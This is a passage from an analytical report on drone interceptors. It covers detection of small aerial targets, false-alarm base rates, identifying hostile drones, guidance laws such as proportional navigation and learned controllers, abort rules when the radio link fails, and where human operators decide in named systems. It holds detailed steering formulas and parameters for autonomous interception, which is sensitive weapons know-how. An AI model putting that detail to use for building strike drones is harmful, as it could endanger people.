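Liang and colleagues' tests come closest to an interceptor's situation because their camera was on a flying drone. They collected 105,294 samples at three sites on a university campus in Nanjing, by day and by night. In the ordinary colour images, 86% of the target boxes were smaller in area than 32 by 32 pixels, and the median target covered about as much area as a square 18 pixels wide. The best of the seven detectors reached an AP50 of 0.685 on these images. On 360-degree images, where the drones took up a smaller share of the picture, the best result was 0.501.

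Those figures partly reflect how hard it is to draw a tight box around something so small. When the overlap requirement rose from 50% to 75%, the best score on colour images fell from 0.685 to 0.186. Moving an 18-pixel box three pixels both horizontally and vertically cuts the overlap to 53%. A rammer may not need a tight box, because it can steer towards the centre of the target. *EventRadar* (2026) therefore reports whether a detection's centre lands on the drone, as well as missed targets and extra boxes. Its tests used an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures, at distances of 700 metres to 1.5 km.

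In Liang and colleagues' sample images, the detector's confidence scores fell from 0.91–1.00 by day to 0.76–0.98 at night, when a drone often appeared as a spot of light with no outline. The detector also wrongly marked pieces of background that looked like distant drones. These conditions were still easier than an interception would be, because an operator kept the camera pointed at the target and the two aircraft stayed a safe distance apart. The median target also appeared as large as the half-metre quadcopter in the table would at about 46 metres.

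A detector can perform much worse on images unlike those it was trained on. *SimD3* (2026) trained one on computer-generated scenes, which included birds as distractors, and on the real dataset DUT-AntiUAV. On DUT-AntiUAV test images, its precision was 0.90 and its recall 0.73. On VisioDect, a real dataset it had not seen in training, precision fell to 0.42 and recall to 0.37, so more than half of its detections were wrong and it missed almost two-thirds of the drones. The VisioDect figures are a much better guide for a buyer, since no training set will contain every sky and drone the interceptor encounters.

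Birds are hard to tell from drones at a distance because the details that distinguish them are lost. *UAV-DETR* (2026) shows a cloudy mountain scene in which two drones and a bird all appear as similar dark spots. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, missed both drones and raised several false alarms. The paper's own detector found both drones and ignored the bird, but a single picture is little evidence of how often it would do so. *SDD-YOLO* (2026) cites earlier work showing that even advanced detectors often miss objects of fewer than 20 pixels and struggle to separate drones from birds. In the wide-angle example, a quadcopter half a metre wide and 20 cm tall would cover about 12 pixels in total at 150 metres.

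A target's movement offers more evidence than a single picture. According to Brooks's slides, a person needs eight pixels on a target to classify it as a threat, while an experimental Sandia method needed only three because it analysed how the pixels changed over time. Sandia called those results preliminary. *AVID* (2026) provides 32,040 pairs of colour and infrared frames from 115 videos for testing such methods on birds. Those videos come from cameras on the ground, though, whereas an interceptor's own motion makes everything in its picture move.

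Many tests of tracking software also skip initial detection, the most important moment in a handover. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) points out that they usually assume the drone is already visible in the first frame. A real system has to find the drone, follow it, and find it again after losing sight of it.

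### Why most alarms can be false

A low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if hostile drones are rare. Suppose a base's sensors generate 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile drones, and the software flags 95% of the hostile drones and 2% of everything else. On average, that gives 9.5 true alarms and 19.8 false ones, so about one alarm in three is correct.

The table shows what moving the threshold might do. The first row is the example above, and the error rates in the other two rows are assumptions.

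| Hostile tracks flagged | Other tracks flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 99% | 10% | 9.9 | 99 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The strictest setting gives the list with the fewest false entries but lets two of the ten attackers through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attackers carry and what other defences the base has.

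The same software's alarms would be far more reliable in a mass attack. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate would produce 475 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% of the alarms would be right. An operator therefore has much less reason to trust an alarm at a quiet base in the United States than during a raid on a Ukrainian city, even with identical equipment.

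A second sensor can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Requiring two independent checks, each with the original error rates, would leave about 9 true alarms and 0.4 false ones. But real errors are often related. A large bird may have a drone-like radar echo and also look like a drone to a distant camera, so the second check would remove fewer false alarms than this calculation implies. Balloons can also cause false alarms, as an incident near El Paso showed.

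To illustrate the operator's problem, Brooks showed a radar display listing 111 targets and asked which, if any, was a real drone intrusion. He also reported that most vendors had not tested their false-positive rates, and that the rates were high for most systems by US Department of Energy standards. Those findings date from 2019, and newer equipment may do better, but when real intrusions are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most alarms are false.

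### Is the drone hostile?

Perfect recognition of drones would not solve this problem. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tracks are drones, of which 10 are hostile and 40 belong to hobbyists, delivery companies or the base itself. A flawless detector would flag all 50, and four out of five would be harmless. The FAA's guide stated in 2019 that detection systems could not determine a drone's intent or threat level. A better camera might reveal a grenade under one quadcopter, but not why another was flying along a fence.

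*Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025), from the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency CISA, assumes that most drone flights near critical infrastructure are harmless. It advises security staff to learn what is normal first, by asking about delivery routes, flying clubs, inspections and local events. They can then look for unusual behaviour, such as a drone that moves from one sensitive building to another, arrives whenever hazardous material does, or flies with its lights covered.

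Each clue can have an innocent explanation. An inspection drone may also follow a perimeter. A drone inside a restricted area may belong to a careless pilot, and CISA notes that such pilots often pose no threat. Remote ID, a radio broadcast of a drone's identity and position, can help staff match a drone to a known flight. CISA treats a missing signal as a possible sign of tampering, but a fault could stop the broadcast, and an attacker could leave Remote ID on.

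The most useful information may be which drones are friendly, and no camera can supply it. The crew needs an up-to-date list of friendly drones and a way to match each one to a track. If the list is late or incomplete, the crew may attack one of their own drones even if the software correctly recognises it as a drone. The FAA suggests that buyers ask whether the software can keep a list of approved drones without the operator's knowledge. Such a list could keep a real intruder off the operator's screen.

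In war, a drone's type can be stronger evidence that it is hostile. Hobbyists don't fly Shaheds, so a Shahed-shaped aircraft crossing the front line towards a power station is almost certainly attacking. A small commercial quadcopter is much harder to judge, because either army or a civilian might be flying it.

### The Intelic test

In late September 2026 the Amsterdam software company Intelic demonstrated the whole chain at a disused airbase by the North Sea. *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Intelic has a €30 million contract with the Dutch defence ministry. Tech.eu describes a three-year partnership to make uncrewed systems from different manufacturers work together through Intelic's command software, Nexus.

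The test began with a mock enemy drone. Nexus combined data from several companies' radars, cameras and other sensors and identified an attack. A reconnaissance drone then took a closer look at the object, and image recognition confirmed that it was an enemy drone. A person made the final decision to launch, and an interceptor with AI guidance flew through cloud and intercepted the target. Engineers followed the process on screens in a mobile command post, where they could select and operate each component from a single control panel.

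The reconnaissance drone is a sensible answer to the pixel problem because it puts a second camera near the target before anyone commits an interceptor. But this takes time, and to inspect a jet-powered drone it would have to fly very fast or already be in the right place. The radar cue still matters because an ordinary camera can detect almost nothing inside a cloud.

The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but it provides little evidence of how reliably they do so. Military Times gives no number of attempts and does not specify whether the interceptor rammed the target or carried an explosive. Image recognition could match the target's appearance to a type of drone, but the organisers had decided in advance that it would count as hostile. A harder test would include birds, civilian aircraft and friendly drones of the same model, and would measure how often the crew launched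 at the wrong target.

In this test, a person approved the launch after the reconnaissance drone's check and before the interceptor's camera had to find the target for itself. Intelic's chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the process could be fully autonomous. He argued that a commander facing a jet-powered drone sometimes has only a few seconds to decide whether to fire.

Much of the delay comes earlier, when people pass information to one another. Military Times reports that Ukrainian forces sometimes still relay decisions by phone or chat app. Anika Kempter, an engineer at Intelic, said automation could save minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. Software could do this by sending tracks and images to the commander automatically, while a person still decides whether to launch. Intelic is already introducing Nexus in Ukraine alongside Delta, the country's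 own battlefield management system. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that Intelic also agreed in May to combine its software with drones from the Ukrainian company TAF Industries, partly to make TAF's Babka reconnaissance drone more autonomous.

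## How does the interceptor steer itself into a moving target?

An interceptor has to fly to where the target will be when it arrives. It can find the right course without knowing the distance to the target, by turning until the direction to the target stops changing. A camera can measure that direction, but a camera fixed to a small drone swings whenever the drone tilts, so much recent research focuses on keeping the target in view. Researchers have hit slow targets outdoors this way, but there is much less evidence that it works against fast or evasive ones. Because the steering runs on board, an attack can continue without a radio link, and the designer has to decide beforehand what will stop it.

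### Pure pursuit and proportional navigation

The simplest rule, pure pursuit, is to fly straight at the target. Suppose a Shahed passes 500 metres in front of an interceptor, crossing from left to right at 50 m/s, and the interceptor flies at 80 m/s. The interceptor has to keep turning right to follow the Shahed and ends up behind it. This tail chase takes 10.3 seconds and ends with the interceptor closing at only 30 m/s. If the interceptor had aimed ahead of the Shahed from the start, it would have hit after 8 seconds at a relative speed of 62 m/s. With an 8 kg interceptor and a 200 kg Shahed, aiming ahead raises the collision energy from 3.5 kJ to 15 kJ.

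Sailors know how to recognise such a collision course. If another ship gets closer but stays on the same compass bearing, the two will collide. The reason lies in the line-of-sight rate, which is how fast the direction to the target turns:

line-of-sight rate = v⊥ / r

Here r is the distance between the two aircraft, and v⊥ is the part of their relative velocity perpendicular to the line between them. If the rate is zero, all the relative motion is along that line, and the distance shrinks to zero.

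Proportional navigation steers towards this condition by turning harder the faster the line of sight turns:

a = N × Vc × line-of-sight rate

The sideways acceleration is a, the closing speed is Vc, and N is a constant the designer chooses, often between 3 and 5. With N = 4, a closing speed of 60 m/s and a rate of 0.05 rad/s, the interceptor must accelerate sideways at 12 m/s², about 1.2 g. Hodžić and Prljača's *EKF-Based Target Estimation for the APN Missile Guidance Using a YOLO-Driven Seeker* describes the method as one of the most widely used for tactical missiles.

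The same rate can mean a large error or a small one, depending on the distance to the target. At 0.05 rad/s, an interceptor that made no correction would miss by 75 metres from 300 metres away and by 3 metres from 60 metres away. The formula gives an acceleration of 12 m/s² in both cases, because the interceptor has five seconds to correct the large error and one second to correct the small one.

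For a target that flies straight, the line-of-sight rate should fall in proportion to r^(N−2), where r is the distance to the target. With N = 4, halving the distance cuts the rate to a quarter, so most of the turning is over well before impact. With N = 2 the rate stays constant, and with a lower N it grows as the interceptor gets closer. If the target keeps turning, it adds to the rate, and the interceptor may be unable to turn hard enough to follow. An interceptor limited to 4 g with N = 4 can fully correct a rate of 0.16 rad/s at a closing speed of 60 m/s, but only 0.075 rad/s at 130 m/s.

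### What one camera can measure

A target's position in the camera image gives its direction. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, a paper from Delft University of Technology, the camera has a 60-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide. If the line of sight to the target rotates at 0.05 rad/s, the target moves across that image at about 55 pixels a second. If the interceptor turns at 0.5 rad/s, the whole image moves ten times as fast. The software therefore has to subtract the interceptor's rotation, which its gyroscopes measure.

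A single picture gives distance only if the software knows the target's size:

distance = focal length in pixels × true width / width in the image

The Delft software estimates a target's distance from its width in the image, assuming a wingspan of 1.7 metres, which covers 19 pixels at 100 metres. At the same distance, a Shahed with a 2.5-metre wingspan would appear to be 68 metres away, and a half-metre quadcopter 340 metres away. If the software measured the 1.7-metre target as four pixels too narrow, its estimate would be 127 metres instead of 100.

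Closing speed is even harder to estimate, because the software has to calculate it from changes in an already uncertain distance. The Delft team found its closing-speed estimates too noisy for proportional navigation, so it used the interceptor's own speed in the formula, with N = 2. The effective N therefore depends on the direction of approach. For an interceptor at 30 m/s and a target at 15 m/s, it is 4 in a tail chase and 1.3 head-on.

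Hodžić and Prljača's missile seeker avoids both problems with a laser rangefinder and a camera on a gimbal, a mount that turns the camera independently of the missile. This equipment adds weight and cost, which matter on a drone that may not survive its first hit.

Image-based steering doesn't need to know the distance to the target. The controller compares where the target appears in the image with where it should appear, and converts the difference into thrust and rotation commands. Dividing the target's width in the image by the rate at which that width is growing also gives a rough time to impact. A target 20 pixels wide and growing by 10 pixels a second is about two seconds away, whatever its true size.

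Every picture is slightly out of date by the time the software has analysed it. *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* puts the delay at 0.13 to 0.16 seconds, long enough for a target at 8 m/s to move about 1.2 metres. Commercial interceptors fly much faster. Altair's *KAiDEN* (2025) lists South Korean company Nearthlab's interceptor of that name at over 250 km/h (69 m/s), so it would travel about 10 metres in 0.15 seconds. Software can correct for the interceptor's own movement by recording it and applying it to the old picture, but it still has to estimate how the target moved in the meantime.

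### Keeping the target in view

A quadcopter accelerates by tilting so that its rotors push it sideways as well as up. To accelerate forward at 12 m/s² without losing height, it has to tilt by about 51 degrees. If its camera points straight ahead in a hover, a target at the same height then appears 51 degrees above the centre of the picture, so a camera that sees 33 degrees above and below its centre would lose sight of the target.

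Mounting the camera 30 degrees upward keeps the target in view both in a hover, when it is 30 degrees below the centre of the image, and at full tilt, when it is 21 degrees above. But the margin in a hover is only three degrees, so braking, which tilts the drone backward, can push the target out of view.

One remedy is to restrict the drone to manoeuvres that keep the target inside a cone around the centre of the picture. The planar-sector paper calculates that a 40-degree cone can cut the available thrust by up to about half in many of the directions needed to follow an agile target. Its alternative imitates skilled FPV pilots, who keep the target close to the vertical centre line but let it move far up or down the picture, so the drone can tilt hard and still meet this constraint.

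Researchers at Beihang University in Beijing tested this on a lifting-wing quadcopter, which has four rotors and a small wing. It attacked a balloon hanging from another quadcopter in winds of 3 to 8 m/s. An attempt counted as a success only if the camera touched the balloon. The interceptor succeeded in nine of ten attempts while the towing quadcopter hovered. When a pilot flew the towing quadcopter along escape routes at 6 to 8 m/s, the paper's table shows 16 hits in 21 attempts, or 76%, although the text gives 71%. The hit rate fell from seven of eight at 30 to 50 metres to three of five beyond 70 metres. The longest successful interception was 138 metres.

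*ISB-NMPC* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, uses predictive control to steer an ordinary quadcopter. Fifty times a second, the software calculates how possible commands would change the drone's motion and the direction to the target over the next half-second. It searches for the sequence of commands that best balances closing in with keeping the target in view, sends only the first command, and starts again. It treats the direction to the target as a point on a sphere around the camera, so it can work with an assumed distance.

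The desired closing speed s depends on how far the target is from the centre of the picture:

s = s_min + α(s_max − s_min), where α = exp[−(k_h e_h² + k_v e_v²)]

The horizontal and vertical errors are e_h and e_v, and k_h and k_v set how much each one counts. When the target is centred, α is 1 and the software commands full speed. As the target moves towards the edge, α falls and so does the commanded speed.

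Hong and colleagues compared four controllers in 30 simulated attacks, each starting about 100 metres from a target that wandered at up to 5 m/s. Predictive control succeeded in 26 and kept the target in view 99% of the time. Planar-sector guidance succeeded in 19 and kept it in view 56% of the time. The controller with the highest average closing speed succeeded only twice, because it often lost sight of the target. The comparison may understate how well planar-sector guidance works, because its designers developed it for an aircraft with a wing.

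All four controllers received the target's true position and speed, so these figures measure steering but not detection. Outdoors, using only the camera, the predictive controller acquired a 30 cm target from about 150 metres and reached 17 m/s. In another flight it pursued a target towed by a quadcopter at about 5 m/s. Hong and colleagues give no hit rate for the outdoor flights.

### Learned steering

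Designers can also train a neural network to steer. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions in a simulator, and the training software adjusts it towards actions that earn a higher score. Anoruo, Tian and colleagues (2026) speed up training in *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* by using a simulator whose equations let the software calculate directly how a small change in the network would change the flight.

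The network receives the interceptor's speed and orientation and the direction to the target, but not the distance to it. It keeps a memory of earlier directions, from which it can infer how the target is moving. The training penalises relative motion across the line of sight and rewards closing speed, so it teaches the same constant-bearing rule as proportional navigation.

In simulation, the network came within 30 cm of about 60% of targets flying at up to 8 m/s, which is close enough for the result to be relevant to ramming. A network trained on a simpler model, which treated the drone as a single point, came that close to about 30%. But the targets flew at constant speed and were always in view, and the detector never made a mistake. Anoruo and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real drone.

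The Delft network controls a fixed-wing aircraft's throttle and control surfaces directly. It trained first on slow, nearby targets, then with greater distances, wind, evasive turns and gaps in detection. In simulation it caught 78% of quickly accelerating targets, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation. But pure pursuit did better against targets flying straight at 20 m/s, catching 92% compared with the network's 70%. The network had trained mostly on slower targets, and pure pursuit's tail chase, though slow, gives it more time to correct its aim.

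Direction of approach mattered more than any other condition the Delft team varied. The network succeeded in 83% of simulated attacks from behind, 47% at 45 degrees and 58% head-on. The high-energy head-on collision is therefore one of the harder ones to achieve. The team counted coming within 3 metres as a success because it assumed the interceptor carried an explosive charge. A ramming drone that came that close would often still miss.

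A learned controller can also behave in ways that its makers cannot explain. The Delft network constantly swings the rudder from side to side, and swings it less as the target appears to get closer. The team tested several explanations and confirmed none. Without an explanation, it is harder to predict what the aircraft would do in conditions outside its training.

### What the flight tests add

| Work | Simulation | Real flights | Target in the flights |
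|---|---|---|---|
| *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* | no hit rate | 9 of 10 with a hovering tow, 16 of 21 with a moving one | balloon on a quadcopter, flown along escape routes at 6–8 m/s |
| Hong and colleagues | 26 of 30 | flights without a hit rate | 30 cm target, almost still or towed at about 5 m/s |
| Anoruo and colleagues | about 60% at up to 8 m/s | none | none |
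| *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* | 83% from behind, 58% head-on | 3 of 6, without contact | fixed-wing aircraft at about 15 m/s, with its operator told to dodge |

The balloon tests are the best evidence for ramming, because they ended in contact. The Delft flights used a more realistic target, a winged aircraft whose operator was trying to avoid a collision. But the pilots steered both aircraft away before impact, so the three successes were approaches that the team judged good enough. Camera images from those approaches gave distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, although the aircraft probably came closer in the last two.

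The Delft team also had its aircraft chase moving targets that existed only in software, so it did not need to break off the chase. The aircraft came within 3 metres in four of eight attempts, including at least three within 1.3 metres. It missed twice, and the team aborted the other two attempts when the aircraft steered away from the target.

None of these tests approached the speeds of the jet-powered drones now flying over Ukraine. The fastest Beihang flight reached 17 m/s, about a third of a Shahed's cruising speed. At higher speeds, the drones travel farther during the same camera delay and the interceptor has less time to correct an error, so these hit rates would probably fall.

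### Starting terminal guidance

The interceptor follows the ground system's cue until its camera finds the target. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* puts the error of a typical radar cue at a few hundred metres, much more than the 35 metres calculated earlier for a radar 2 km from its target. At 10 km, a one-degree error amounts to 175 metres.

According to GreyB, Nearthlab's patent has the interceptor follow the target at a set distance during this first stage. Its two triggers for terminal guidance, recognition score and distance, each have a weakness. A single high score may come from a bird, and waiting for five high-scoring pictures in a row at 25 pictures a second takes 0.2 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 20 metres at a closing speed of 100 m/s. The distance trigger is only as accurate as the distance estimate. If a camera estimated distance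 by assuming a 1.7-metre wingspan, a trigger set to 100 metres would start terminal guidance 147 metres from a Shahed but only 29 metres from a half-metre quadcopter.

Starting terminal guidance too late can make a hit impossible. At a closing speed of 100 m/s, an interceptor that starts at 100 metres has one second left to steer. If it can pull 4 g and loses 0.15 seconds to camera delay, it can move about 14 metres sideways, too little to correct a 35-metre error. To correct that much, it would have to start at about 150 metres, where the half-metre quadcopter in the earlier example was only 5.5 pixels wide. Better radar data reduces the error the interceptor has to correct, and a longer lens lets it start correcting sooner.

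In the Delft flights, a pilot aimed the interceptor at the target by hand, and the team turned on the network after seeing a detection on the video feed. In the first attempt against a real aircraft, the detector had picked out a bird or another aircraft. The operators had the video in front of them but mistook the object for the target and started the attack.

### After a miss or a lost target

After flying through one of the software targets, the Delft aircraft turned sharply back towards it. Training runs had ended at interception, so the network had never learned what to do afterwards and steered as if it still had to intercept the target behind it.

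An interceptor that misses a Shahed head-on at 80 m/s and turns at 4 g needs about 6 seconds to reverse direction, then another 12 or so to catch up for a second pass. By then the Shahed has flown nearly a kilometre towards whatever the crew is defending. Instead of a second pass, Nearthlab's patent describes a second interceptor that follows in a battery-saving mode and takes over if the first one misses.

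An interceptor can also continue its attack after losing sight of the target, because its tracking software can keep predicting the target's position for a while. In one successful Delft attempt, the detector found nothing for at least 1.7 seconds before the interceptor picked up the real target again. But in the first attempt, this continued prediction kept the interceptor flying after the bird or unknown aircraft even when the detector had found nothing for 3.7 seconds, which is about 110 metres of flight at 30 m/s.

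The interceptor can also mistake another object for its target. The Delft software accepted every detection with a confidence score above 0.3 and had no way to tell the intended target from others. During one attempt, its distance estimate jumped from 12 metres to 54 before falling to 4, possibly because the detector switched between false targets.

A check on movement can catch some of these errors. With the Delft camera taking 25 pictures a second, a target 100 metres away that crosses at 20 m/s moves about 9 pixels between pictures, once the software has removed the interceptor's own rotation, so a detection 100 pixels away must be something else. After a gap of 1.7 seconds, however, the real target could be more than 350 pixels from its last position, so the software would also accept a bird or a friendly drone that far away.

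### If the radio link fails

In the balloon tests, the interceptor did all the computing on board. A drone like this needs nothing from the ground once it has found its target, which makes it hard to jam. But if the crew loses the link and then discovers a mistake, they cannot call it back.

The Delft flights show that an abort can work in easy conditions. The pilots' sticks had no effect while the network controlled the aircraft, but a pilot could switch the network off by radio. Both pilots watched from the ground and turned the aircraft away in time. None of the flight-test papers reports cutting the link during an attack. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Intercepting Threats in a Flash* (2024), a brochure for the KAiDEN, advertises live video for the operator. The video could also reveal a wrong target, but only while the link lasts.

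A designer could let the interceptor continue unless it receives an order to stop. It would then keep working under jamming, but nobody could correct a mistake after the link failed. Alternatively, the interceptor could continue only while the ground station keeps sending permission, but an enemy could then protect the target by jamming the signal.

A compromise is for the interceptor to break off if the link fails before terminal guidance and continue if it fails afterwards. In a fast head-on attack that begins terminal guidance at 150 metres, the interceptor would be beyond recall for at most 1.5 seconds. In a tail chase with a closing speed of 13 m/s, it could be beyond recall for more than 11 seconds, so the rule would also need a time limit.

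An abort order has to arrive early enough for the interceptor to avoid the target. At 4 g, an interceptor needs about 0.4 seconds to move 3 metres sideways. At a closing speed of 100 m/s, the gap shrinks by 40 metres in that time, so an order that arrives within the last 40 metres may be too late. The interceptor also needs somewhere to go after an abort. Hong and colleagues' quadcopter levels off and hovers if its steering software keeps failing, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and needs a safe area in which to circle or land.

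Some abort rules can work without a link. The software could break off the chase if the interceptor leaves a permitted area or goes too long without detecting the target. In the two Delft attempts, a two-second limit would have stopped the chase after the wrong object and allowed the successful interception to continue, provided the detection gap in the successful attempt was no longer than 1.7 seconds. A one-second limit would have stopped both attempts.

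## At which points does a person decide?

A person can decide at five points: when the crew declares a track hostile, when the interceptor launches, when its video shows the target, when software takes over the steering, and while the attack can still be aborted. Few systems use all five. With Anvil, the Bumblebee V2 and the MARSS Interceptor, a person orders the launch or the attack, and software steers the last part of the flight. Their makers publish much less about how late a person can stop the attack, or what the drone does if the radio link fails.

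### The five decision points

An operator deciding whether to declare a track hostile usually sees a map symbol with a position, speed and heading, and perhaps a software label or a ground camera picture. The fusion software has already grouped the sensor reports by object, and the operator can do little to check the grouping. Declaring a track hostile does not necessarily authorise an attack. *Defensive Counter-Air Operations*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, places the final approval later, after somebody has confirmed the identification again.

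The person who orders the launch often works from the same screen. When paratroopers first trained with the Bumblebee V2 in April 2026, they learned to read radar, sensor and camera data and decide within moments when to launch, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, Paratroopers Test New Counter-UAS*. If an interceptor can return and land, a crew can send it up for a closer look before anyone has identified the target. Otherwise, they may lose the drone once they launch it, even if they call off the attack.

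Once the interceptor is close, an operator can confirm the target on the interceptor's video. This is the first chance to notice that the camera has found a bird or a friendly drone instead of the object on the radar track. The operator has little time to check, because with the 60-degree camera in the earlier example, a half-metre quadcopter is only eight pixels wide at 100 metres, and an Anvil flying at 45 m/s covers that distance in 2.2 seconds. A quadcopter interceptor could hover while the operator looks, at the risk of letting the target get away, but a winged interceptor has to keep flying. The Intelic test avoided the problem by having a reconnaissance drone take a picture of the target before the interceptor launched.

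Next, the operator hands the steering over to terminal guidance. If the software locks on before the operator commits to the attack, the operator can first check which object it has marked, but if it locks on afterwards, it may lock on to something other than the intended target.

With an explosive interceptor, someone or something also has to arm the charge. *Interceptor Training and Employment* (2026), a white paper on preparing American crews, lists discipline in arming and recovery among the skills they need. A rammer has no charge to arm, so starting terminal guidance may be the last thing anyone does to make the attack happen.

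If the operator can only abort, the attack goes ahead unless they act. They can watch the video while the link lasts, but the target, launch and steering have already been decided. Even a correct abort order can come too late for the interceptor to turn away.

### How the named systems divide the work

The US Marine Corps plans to add Anvil to the counter-drone system that protects its bases. The system is at five installations so far, and the Corps intends to have it at 34 by fiscal year 2033. According to Marine Corps Systems Command, after a track is marked "hostile", an operator uses Lattice to order the intercept, which Anvil flies by itself. The command does not specify in its announcement whether a person or the software marks the track as hostile.

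Noble, the reseller, says the operator checks the video before the strike, which Anvil makes "once authorized". This is compatible with the Marine Corps account if the operator first sends Anvil out and later approves the strike, but the Marine Corps mentions only one command. If there is only one, the operator may be approving a strike on a target seen only as a symbol on a map.

The Army's phrase for the Bumblebee V2, "with operator oversight", is vague, but Scher was more specific in April. He told reporters that soldiers fly the first version, the V1, into its target by hand. With the V2, the operator would "push a button for that final terminal kill", and the drone would then lock on and fly itself, as SIGNAL Magazine's *Initial Counter-Drone Technologies Deliver a Sting* reports. The operator would therefore start the final attack deliberately, not just watch it.

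It's less clear whether the operator sees the lock before pressing the button. In Scher's description, the lock seems to come after the button press. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) describes a mode in which the drone holds its position while the operator tries to get a lock, which would let the operator check the lock first. Janes also reports that in July operators still made small changes to the speed during the final approach. Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley, the task force's senior enlisted adviser, said that changing speed at that stage was the hardest part for any operator to master.

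The best evidence on who picks the target concerns the V1. A source close to Perennial told Rozouvan, in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, that the drone's software identifies possible targets, "which the human operator then chooses from". The source added that Perennial does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. A sales pamphlet quoted by DroneXL (2026) advertises software that highlights soldiers, vehicles and aerial drones before the pilot spots them. The V2 probably works the same way, but the Army's accounts do not confirm it.

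The pamphlet also advertises autonomous terminal guidance, which is hard to reconcile with Scher's description of the V1 as flown by hand. The guidance may have worked only against targets on the ground, or US soldiers may not have been using it.

An operator launches the MARSS Interceptor-MR, the 8 kg drone from the earlier collision examples, after sensors detect a threat, and the drone's onboard camera acquires the target only after take-off. This sequence comes from *INTERCEPTOR-MR*, a product page from EOS, the Australian company that agreed to buy the Interceptor business. The page also advertises a "fully automatic vertical launch", which presumably refers to the take-off and not to the decision to launch.

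MARSS's outline, reproduced by Unmanned Airspace, places "positive identification" after the camera acquires the target, but does not specify whether a person or the software makes the identification. According to Militarnyi's *Interceptor for "Less Than $50 Thousand"*, the operator can cancel the attack through MARSS's command system, NiDAR, and the drone then returns to base. None of these accounts gives the last moment at which the operator can cancel. MARSS states that the aircraft reached "fully autonomous flight status" in early 2024, but this describes how it flies, not who chooses the target.

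AeroStrike is a 1.4 kg interceptor without explosives from the British company Drone Defence. The company's feature list in Unmanned Airspace's *Drone Defence launches AeroStrike high-speed C-UAS interceptor* includes an "operator-in-the-loop" and "automated or manual intercept control". According to Militarnyi's *Drone Defence Develops AeroStrike Kinetic Drone Interceptor With 270 km/h Speed*, the operator makes the final decision to engage and can then fly the drone by hand or leave the steering to software. NextGenDefense attributes the automated terminal guidance to AeroTracker, an application that Drone Defence also uses to monitor and assign flights. If part of that guidance runs on the ground, it would stop working when the link fails.

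US, Polish and Romanian forces already use Merops (Hepburn, 2026, *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO's Eastern Flank*). Its interceptor, the Surveyor, can ram a target or detonate a 4.4-pound (2 kg) warhead nearby. It offers both automatic terminal guidance and full remote piloting, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat*. Soldiers training in Poland flew it with game controllers (*Western soldiers are turning to Xbox controllers*).

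When jamming cuts its satellite and radio links, the Surveyor can reportedly home in on a target by itself, using thermal, radio-frequency or radar sensors. If a person must assign the target before the link fails, jamming takes away only the chance to abort. Otherwise, the software also chooses what to hit.

Ukraine uses both hand-flown and self-guiding interceptors. A pilot typically flies the Sting, which carries an explosive, by watching its thermal camera feed. The pilot can be far from the interceptor. In April 2026, the Ukrainian member of parliament Maryan Zablotskyy flew one from about 2,000 km away. At that distance, the pilot relies entirely on the screen and reports from the rest of the crew. Merops, which has automatic guidance, entered service in Ukraine in about June 2024, but pilots still fly other interceptors by hand.

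The operator of Blaze, an explosive interceptor from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, decides very late whether to attack. Ground sensors identify a hostile drone and launch the interceptor automatically, according to Reardon, in *Origin Robotics showcases Beak bomber and Blaze interceptor UAS*. Blaze finds and approaches the target, and the operator receives a request for visual confirmation only when the interceptor is within striking range. The operator can order an attack, a return to base or self-destruction. Blaze can work up to 16 km away, so the video link must work at long range.

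In the table, "not published" means the answer is not in the descriptions named above. A dagger (†) marks systems that carry an explosive charge in at least one version.

| System | Who designates the target | Who launches | Who steers at the end | Is an abort possible, and until when? | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil† | not published | operator | onboard software | not published | not published |
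| Bumblebee V2 | probably the operator, from objects the software marks | soldier | software, with speed corrections by the operator | not published | not published |
| MARSS Interceptor-MR | not published | operator | onboard software | yes, latest moment not published | not published |
| AeroStrike | operator makes the final decision to engage | not published | pilot or software | not published | not published |
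| Merops† | not published | crew | pilot or onboard software | not published | reportedly homes in by itself |
| Sting†, flown by hand | pilot or crew | crew | pilot | pilot can steer away while the link lasts | pilot loses control, drone's response not published |
| Blaze† | sensors, then the operator confirms | automatic | onboard software | operator can refuse at the request, later not published | unclear |

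The entry for Blaze is unclear because Reardon's sentence about lost communication could mean either that the operator can choose to make the drone self-destruct or that the drone does so automatically when the link fails.

With the last column empty, an outsider can't judge how much control a person keeps under jamming. The gaps don't show that the designers ignored the problem, since makers have a good reason to withhold answers that could help an enemy decide what to jam. A military buyer can ask the maker in confidence and test the answer.

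### Four patterns of control

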